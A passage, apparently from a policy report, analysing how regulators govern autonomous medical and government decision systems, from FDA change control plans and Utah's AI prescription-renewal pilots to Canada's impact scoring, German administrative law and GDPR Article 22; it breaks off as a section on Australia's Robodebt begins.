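Testing for retinopathy combined several advantages that other diagnoses lack. The disease already had a detailed grading scale, so researchers could agree on the right answer. Treatment works best before patients notice symptoms. The software's decision leads to an appointment or another test, never directly to treatment, and a specialist examines everyone it refers.

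The alternative was also often no test. When it authorised IDx-DR, the FDA said that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. Although the system misses 13 per cent of cases, it detects more disease than no examination would. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Wolf and colleagues compared autonomous testing with the usual referral to an eye doctor in 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22 per cent of those referred to an eye doctor completed an eye exam. The participants were 8 to 21 years old, younger than the patients for whom the FDA had authorised the system.

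The benefit still depends on patients returning for yearly tests. The approval was based on the assumption that they will, but the software cannot guarantee it. Someone who gets a clear result and does not return for three years loses the protection of yearly testing, and may feel safer than before.

The FDA's De Novo authorisation created a new category of device. This made applying easier for later developers, who could show that their products were substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in 2022. Both look for the same disease. In 2024 it also cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera, which widened the operating domain without changing the diagnosis.

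ChestLink, radiology software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It does this only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Even these easy cases carry risk, since a tumour in an X-ray reported as normal may go unseen for months. They are suitable for automation because the software can set a very high threshold for "normal" and escalate everything else.

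### Changing an approved model

An approval applies to the version the regulator examined. Developers want to retrain a model as they collect more data, but a significant change normally requires a new application. This discourages improvements, even ones that would make the device safer.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The developer can then make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The agency's final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024, divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

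Suppose the developer of an eye test wants permission to retrain its model once a year and to add a second camera. The plan might require each new version to reach 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity on photographs from 800 new patients, with separate results for each camera. If a version fails, the old one stays in use. A version that also detected glaucoma would be outside the plan, however well it performed, because it would have a new purpose.

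If the protocol lets the developer test every version on the same 800 patients, one will sooner or later pass by luck. If it lets each version be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 87 to 77 per cent without violating the protocol. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally approved prevents these losses from accumulating.

Language models raise a harder problem because the developer of the medical product often doesn't control the model inside it. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been using a tool that summarises text to test change control plans in its AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and companies try out rules before applying them. AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA AI Airlock* asks whether such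 a plan could let the developer replace the underlying model with a newer one, for example Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6. The tool's purpose would stay the same, but the new model may make different mistakes, and tests designed around the old model's weaknesses could miss them. Treating the swap like a routine retraining would stretch the idea of a predetermined change very far.

### Learner plates for medical AI

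The British proposal for provisional approval starts from the same difficulty. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body set up by the MHRA, reported on 10 September 2026. In its foreword, the commission writes that any technology "has to prove its worth". According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission believes existing rules mainly suit products that change little after a regulator has assessed them.

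The commission therefore recommends authorising new AI models in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the first stage to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals or other providers would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and it would receive fuller authorisation only after it had proved safe in practice. According to HTN, the first users could be providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and a duty to gather evidence. Devices would still be monitored continuously after full authorisation.

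This is close to the gradual expansion that Bishop and colleagues analysed, so a first year without incidents in three well-run hospitals would give little assurance about how the software would perform in an overstretched clinic with older equipment. The learner stage also needs a pass mark fixed in advance, as IDx-DR had. Otherwise a hospital that has reorganised its work around a model will find it hard to give it up, and provisional approval may become permanent by default.

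Clinicians would supervise the model during the learner stage, which brings back the problem of automation bias. A clinician who follows the model's suggestions will record few disagreements, and the model will look better than it is. Having clinicians decide some cases before seeing the model's answer would give much better evidence than counting how often they overrule it.

Developers of many AI products place them in Class I, the lowest class of device, by self-declaration and then only register them. The British commission also found that this leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood, and it suggests that some may need more oversight before use. It made this suggestion in 2026, when the FDA was instead expanding the range of products that need no prior approval.

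On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations and set out initial next steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA opened applications the same day for a third phase of the AI Airlock, on monitoring devices after they go on sale. Under the staged scheme, the medical regulator would decide whether a model may start, as a learner, to treat patients, whereas a Utah waiver explicitly carries no approval from the state.

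## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah lets an AI system decide whether patients may renew their prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, and operates under a waiver, so no outside body has certified it. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved such a programme. Renewals look like a cautious place to start because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and most people who take a daily pill can safely continue. The dispute in Utah is about patients who can no longer safely take their medicine.

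### What the state waived

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic, the AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months from signature. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that the first prescription renewals began in December.

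Utah agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the system, as long as the system only renews prescriptions for Utah residents and Doctronic keeps to the terms. The state also relaxed its telehealth rules. For instance, the system does not have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, as a human telehealth provider must. The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor who works for Doctronic merely for being the named prescriber on the system's renewals, provided the doctor has not dealt directly with the patient or another provider.

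This clause is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in which the office tells the public that a licensed professional is responsible in every clinical pilot and that the licensing standards for that person are "untouched". In Doctronic's case, the state has set aside some of those standards for the doctor whose name is on the prescription.

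As under any Utah waiver, patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service could make this difficult. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the statement and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The office now forbids companies in the programme to disclaim liability broadly, and requires them to carry insurance or set money aside. But according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues, published on 31 August 2026, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

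Utah cannot waive federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs. The FDA could require authorisation once doctors stop approving each renewal, because its exemption for decision-support software does not cover software that makes decisions on its own. The office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's powers, but how the FDA will use those powers remains unclear.

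### How the system handles a request

The patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks that the names match and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about why they take the medicine, whether it works, what else they take, and whether they have had side effects, allergies or new illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. The patient pays $4.

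The agreement sets these limits:

- The system may only renew a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days.
- It may not change the dose or any other part of the treatment.
- It may not renew controlled drugs.
- The medicine must be on a list of 192.
- After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. The number depends on the medicine, and the agreement does not specify it.

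The system must escalate a request to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having complications from the medicine. It must also escalate cases that exceed "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not define. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

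### Three phases, with and without pass marks

Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, reduces human review in three phases:

1. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

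The proposal lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor's review. But it sets no pass marks, so if Doctronic reported 80 per cent agreement, the office would have to decide then whether that was good enough.

Utah's next agreement, with Legion Health, was stricter. It covers a system that renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion therefore fails if doctors disagree with 5 or more of the first 250 decisions, or 10 or more of the next 1,000.

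The second test is much harder to pass by luck. If doctors would disagree with 2 per cent of the system's decisions in the long run, the system has a 44 per cent chance of passing the first test but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the second. By the second test, however, patients have already received the medicines.

The office has since changed the rule for leaving phase one of the Doctronic pilot. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement because 250 patients spread over 192 medicines is little more than one patient per medicine. Under the old rule, the system could have started renewing a blood thinner without prior review based on its record with allergy tablets.

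Press reports often made the system sound more independent than the contract allowed. Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, wrote on 8 January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", although a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Doctronic encouraged this impression by advertising, in its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which the contract grants only from phase two. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes direct oversight as ending after 250 cases and omits the 1,000 reviews that follow. It also dates the 12-month pilot from January 2026, although the term began in October 2025.

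### What the first results measure

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The first doctor to review them agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other cases the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

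The 97 per cent figure favours the system because the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have agreed with the system in only 83 per cent of cases. Even 97 per cent would fall short of Legion's first pass mark, and the first doctor's 91 per cent approval rate would miss it by a wide margin.

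Doctors also disagree with each other, so 91 per cent does not mean that 9 per cent of the renewals were wrong. In slides prepared for the medical board, the State of Utah claimed that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, a pass mark of 98 per cent would have been unrealistic for such a wide range of medicines, though it may be realistic for Legion's narrower list.

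The system escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Doctors considered 69 per cent of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be sensible, but the earlier agreement rate would not apply to the changed system.

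All of the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has started its own review, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are conducting it.

On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER published later figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two doctors disagreed with the system over safety in 13 of the renewals they reviewed.

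The AI therefore completed renewals for at most 26 per cent of requests, far below the 72 per cent in the first results. The two figures may be compatible, since the 72 per cent probably leaves out people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine not on the list. The lower figure still matters for the claim that the system widens access to medicines. If the 13 flagged cases came from the roughly 600 completed renewals, they make up just over 2 per cent of them. Cases like these would have reached a pharmacy if nobody had checked first, though none is known to have caused injury and Doctronic reports no adverse events.

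Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. However, the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its January launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its original term ended in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ, the office must decide whether to continue the pilot, but the FAQ does not record a decision.

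The new rule could keep some medicines in phase one for a long time. The contract lists medicines in nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If these are the groups that must each reach 250 prescriptions, the total is 2,250. At fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, reaching that total would take almost three years, but the signed agreement allows only one extension of up to 12 months. Popular groups would reach 250 much sooner, and rarely requested ones might never leave phase one.

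### How much 250 cases can prove

If doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 cases, then by the sample-size formula they can be 95 per cent confident only that the serious error rate is no higher than about 1.2 per cent. If they find none in all 1,250 cases of the first two phases, that limit falls to about 0.24 per cent. At 100,000 renewals a year, these limits correspond to up to 1,200 and 240 serious errors a year, respectively.

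These limits are optimistic for two reasons. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, so the cases are not fully independent. Reviewers may also miss serious errors. The doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a bleeding ulcer, the system and the doctor could agree and both be wrong.

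Phase one would therefore expose a system that often makes dangerous mistakes, but it cannot show that such mistakes are rare. For blood thinners, even the new rule requires only 250 cases before the system may renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. A serious error rate of 1 per cent could easily go unnoticed at that stage.

### Whether renewals are low-risk

The low-risk label came from the applicant, Doctronic, whose proposal argued that limited routine refills "can be characterized as a lower risk patient encounter" and so deserve less scrutiny from regulators. The proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, and it did not test renewals. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas the risk in a renewal is that something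 has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

The label suits much of the list, including vitamin D, laxatives, allergy tablets and melatonin, but not the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can turn a stomach ulcer into a dangerous bleed. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, gave this example in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He often finds after six months that a patient's medical history or situation has changed. Flecainide, also on the list, treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, is much safer from day to day, but patients need blood tests to check whether the dose is still right.

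How quickly the harm appears matters as much as how bad it is. Someone who takes slightly too much levothyroxine for a week will probably come to little harm, so a doctor who reviews the renewal a few days later can still correct it. A patient with a bleeding ulcer may not be able to wait that long. Phase two, in which doctors check decisions afterwards, is therefore a reasonable safeguard for medicines that cause harm slowly, but a poor one for medicines that can cause serious harm within days.

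Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner is at greater risk of a clot or a stroke. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Only some of these deaths result from trouble getting a renewal, since people also stop because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes people who cannot afford the medicine. Making renewals easier can therefore help patients, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of this benefit about three months into the pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

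### The medical board asks for a suspension

Eleven of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter on 20 April 2026 calling for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may spend years on outdated treatment. Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn, so the failure to consult the board beforehand is hard to defend.

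The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They noted that the board only advises the division, and objected that it had written its letter outside a public meeting. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

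The state's reply was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension. If a doctor approves each prescription, patients are at little more risk than with an ordinary online service. But the reply did not address the board's main objection, which was about what happens once a doctor no longer approves each one. The state relied on phase one to demonstrate "consistent safety" but did not give a number.

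Other experts were also divided. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the programme a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He and other experts told Perrone that they do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. By contrast, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) described the pilot as "a measured step" with meaningful safeguards.

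The board did gain influence. It now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on new proposals.

### What the system cannot see

Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not why a doctor prescribed them or what the latest blood test found. Critics wanted the state to require access to the patient's full health record. In its May memorandum, the office considered three options: requiring access to the record or a free video visit, recommending them and recording why patients decline, or leaving the pilot as it was. It chose the second.

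Its main argument was that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter standard too. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill using the pharmacy's own records, without asking the prescriber. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and requiring a record could exclude many of the people who would benefit most.

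The office conceded that the comparison was incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledged that missing information matters most in chronic care, which Doctronic's system handles.

The memorandum's weakest argument relies on the list of medicines. The office reasoned that full records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum also cites kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests as useful information that a full record would provide. Metformin, several statins and levothyroxine are all on the list. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) similarly reported that the trial excluded high-risk medications.

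Jaiswal and colleagues made the same criticism in August. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public documents showing that the system had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and concluded, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Doctronic's proposal requires the system to ask patients whether they have completed the appropriate tests. But a patient can truthfully answer yes without knowing that a result was abnormal.

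The office's own proposals for specific medicines deal with this problem better than its general recommendation does. They include:

- **Blood thinners.** The system would ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and escalate if the patient answered yes to anything. The first renewal would last 30 days. The patient would see a doctor at about day 90, and a doctor would review the case twice a year after that. Current blood tests would have to be on file.
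- **Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.** The patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.
- **Steroids.** The system could not renew short courses, and patients on long-term prednisone would have to see a doctor by day 60 and every three months after that.
- **Flecainide.** The office wanted it off the list, along with similar heart rhythm drugs.

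Proposing these conditions was in effect an admission that the original boundary was too wide. Requiring blood tests on file and regular visits to a doctor would leave the system far less to decide about blood thinners. The proposal still missed ticagrelor, which the contract lists in the same class and which also increases bleeding. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Its FAQ does not mention the blood-thinner conditions among the changes to the contract.

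### The pilots that followed

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new pilots for prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. August AI is running another renewal pilot, and Expect Fitness provides the physical therapy.

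Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than renewals. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, though doctors must still review every case. The system may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels. It must turn away or escalate children, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and severe cases, and it may not prescribe oral acne medicine.

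| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew medicines from a list of 192 | Renew psychiatric medicines | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per group | First 250 requests | Every prescription at first, by two doctors |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the contract | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |
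| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term monthly sample | 5–10% | Random sample, size not stated in the summary | At least 10% |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always end the automated process. A system with a high average agreement rate can still make a few dangerous errors, so it makes sense to also require that it never miss a hard stop. Legion has hard stops too, including signs of suicidal thoughts or mania.

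The office describes starting a new treatment as a greater clinical responsibility than renewing an old one. That is true for the same medicine, but less so across these pilots, because the medicines differ. Renewing a blood thinner for a patient with an ulcer can cause fatal bleeding, while an unnecessary acne cream may irritate the skin, and the patient can stop using it.

The later agreements also have stronger safeguards for when something goes wrong. In the acne and physical therapy pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed agreement requires the company to report any adverse outcomes it learns of, but sets no such deadline and does not automatically restore full review.

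## Automated decisions by government agencies

Utah's AI office negotiates separate limits for each medical pilot. Canada's federal government instead has its departments complete the same questionnaire, and the score determines whether a system may make decisions about people without human involvement. Germany allows full automation only where an official would have had no choice to make. Under EU data protection law, the test is whether a human takes a real part in a decision with serious effects. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed false or unproven debts from about 433,000 people, is a hard case for the Canadian, German and EU approaches.

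### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that use AI or simple fixed rules, even if they only assist an official. It does not apply to some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest revision to 24 June 2025. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*.

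Before a department launches a system, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. Data accounts for up to 55 of these, effects on people and the environment for up to 52, and the type of decision for only 8. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, and a department can take 15 per cent off its risk score only if it earns at least 80 per cent of them (62 points). The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

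| Impact level | Share of maximum | Points | Final decision | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | 0–43 | System may decide | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | 44–85 | System may decide | At least one expert |
| III (high) | 51–75% | 86–127 | Human must decide | At least one expert |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | 128–169 | Human must decide | At least two experts, with separate reports |

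The points in the table assume rounding to the nearest whole per cent. The peer review requirements come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The line between Levels II and III, where a human must take over, was already in the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat's draft for the 2025 revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept it there.

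Peer review is weaker than certification because the department picks the expert, and its own senior official decides what to do about the criticisms. The expert checks the answers to the questionnaire, then examines the system, its data and its safeguards. The department must publish the review or a summary before launch. In both the 2023 text and the draft, a Level III system needs approval from the department's top civil servant. Only a Level IV system needs approval from outside the department, which comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

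Two of the scoring rules make systems look safer than they may be. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance lowers the impact level. The deduction for mitigation can also remove the need for a human in the decision. A system with 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, is in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to about 81, or 48 per cent, and it may decide alone. Departments earn mitigation points for measures such as consultations, audit trails and privacy assessments. These are worth having, but they don't reduce the harm a wrong decision does to the person who receives it.

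### A system three points below the line

Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs the country's unemployment insurance, used the questionnaire for a model that sorts requests to recalculate old claims. A corrected employment record, for example, may mean a claimant was paid too much or too little. About 300,000 of these requests arise each year, and more than 1.7 million arose during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and let officers concentrate on the others. Officers check a random sample of the closed cases and recalculate any claim that the claimant asks about.

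Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the model 30 risk points:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses personal information | 4 |
| Combines data from several sources | 4 |
| Connects to other IT systems | 4 |
| Uses people's information in decisions about them | 2 |
| Partly automates the decision | 2 |
| Service would be slow or inefficient without it | 2 |
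| Little or no impact in each of five areas, such as health and economic interests | 5 |
| Effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| Concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Four answers on who collects and controls the data, and how secret they are | 4 |

The department used an earlier form, which seems to match an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. That version sets the maximum raw impact score at 126 points. On that scale, the model scored 23.8 per cent, which is Level I. Its mitigation score was 29 out of 46, too low for the deduction. A raw impact score of 33 points would have put the model at 26.2 per cent and Level II, which would have required a peer review.

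A different answer to one question could have added those three points. The department said that the project was not in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. In an earlier assessment of a very similar model, also published as Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the same branch had answered yes to that question and received three points. The branch did not explain the change in the later assessment.

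The earlier model scored only 27 points but was rated Level II, because the department used an even older form. World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that the secretariat has changed the scoring. The later model therefore got a lower level despite having more points, and neither number is good evidence that the risk had changed.

The department also gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. It reported that the model connects to other IT systems, which counted four points against it, but under mitigation it said that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other system, which earned it a point. A peer reviewer would probably have asked about this, but Level I systems don't get peer review.

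According to the earlier assessment, a recalculation had about a 10 per cent chance of changing anything, and the model was 90 per cent accurate in identifying "no change". That accuracy figure is not enough to judge the model, because a program that labelled every claim "no change" would also be right about 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer would need to know how many of the claims that deserved more money the model had closed by mistake.

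The department estimated that such a mistake costs the claimant a median of C$300 and an average of C$900. Suppose it closes 100,000 claims and 5 per cent of them should have led to a higher benefit. At the average loss, those 5,000 people would lose a total of C$4.5 million. The department called the effects reversible, and officers can correct a claim, but most of these people would have no reason to ask for a correction.

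### Study permits that only a human can refuse

A newer assessment shows a department using less autonomy than its score allows. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports that the immigration department's tool for study permit extensions received 58 risk points and 69 mitigation points. On the current scale, the deduction for mitigation lowers the risk score to about 49, or 29 per cent, which is Level II. The tool would need eight fewer risk points to reach Level I.

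At Level II the system could decide alone, but the department lets it confirm only that a routine applicant meets the requirements for the student programme. The system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. An officer still checks for crime and security risks and makes the final decision. To limit automation bias, the department doesn't tell officers what rules the system used. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* describes a similar arrangement for visitor visa applications from overseas.

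Automating only approvals is a sensible limit, because a wrong refusal can end somebody's studies, while an officer can still catch a wrong approval. The sorting can still do harm, though, because applicants whom the system passes over have to wait for an officer, and the average extension took 162 days when the department announced the tool. If the system passes over one group more often without good reason, that group waits longer, even though only humans refuse applications.

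### Germany's line between rules and judgement

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to leave an administrative act entirely to a machine if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means the law lets the official choose between outcomes. A margin of assessment means the official must apply a standard that calls for personal judgement, such as whether an exam answer deserves a pass, and courts review the result only to a limited extent.

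German law decides which decisions can be automated by whether the authority has discretion, rather than by how much is at stake. An authority has no discretion when a driver reaches eight penalty points. It must withdraw the licence, even if the driver will lose a job as a result, so a machine could make that decision if a statute allowed it. Permission to put two café tables on the pavement is usually discretionary and therefore stays with an official, though very little depends on it. A rule based on risk would automate the café permission first.

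The German rule protects people's claim to have someone consider their circumstances. When a legislature grants discretion, it expects an official to weigh the individual case, and a program that applies the same weights to everyone hasn't done so, however good its results. In Canada, the need for discretion only adds points to a system's impact score. The immigration department acknowledged that its study-permit tool makes assessments that require judgement or discretion, and the tool was still rated Level II. In Germany, that acknowledgement would rule out fully automating the decision.

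Drawing the line at discretion also has practical advantages. A decision that involves no discretion normally has one correct answer, so an auditor can count the system's mistakes. A lawyer can usually tell from the statute whether a decision involves discretion, without estimating anybody's losses.

Even a decision with no discretion depends on facts, and a program can apply the correct rule to inaccurate facts. Under section 24 of the same act, an authority that uses automatic systems must therefore consider relevant facts the person concerned provides that the automatic procedure would miss. Under separate rules for tax and social benefits, the authority may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle it.

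### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies alongside the EU AI Act, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A parking fine has a legal effect, so even a small fine can qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

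Much therefore depends on the word "solely". According to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance*, European data protection authorities accept that Article 22 does not apply if a human reviews the recommendation and considers other factors, but a token review is not enough. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for public bodies in London, adds that the review should be timely and competent.

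The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a way around Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

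The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if Article 22 covered only the lender, which can't explain the score because it doesn't know how it works. SCHUFA does know, but would have had no duty under that article to explain it.

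The same reasoning could apply when a government splits a decision between agencies. Suppose one office gives benefit claims a fraud score, and another stops payment for 98 of every 100 people above a certain score. The court would probably treat the score as the decision, even though an official signs each letter. If the second office looked at other evidence and stopped payment for only 40 of the 100, the score would look more like advice. The court gave no percentage, so the cases in between are uncertain. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, as it was for doctors, because the score may be accurate.

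Britain's Home Office had made an argument like SCHUFA's about a tool that sorted visa applications. According to *When is a decision automated?*, the department said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office promised to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on the argument.

Britain has since replaced Article 22 in its own law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a person approve decisions without reviewing them, but LOTI expects the act to relax the restrictions on solely automated decisions.

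### How Robodebt calculated debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to find overpaid welfare benefits. It used no machine learning, and its central calculation was simple division.

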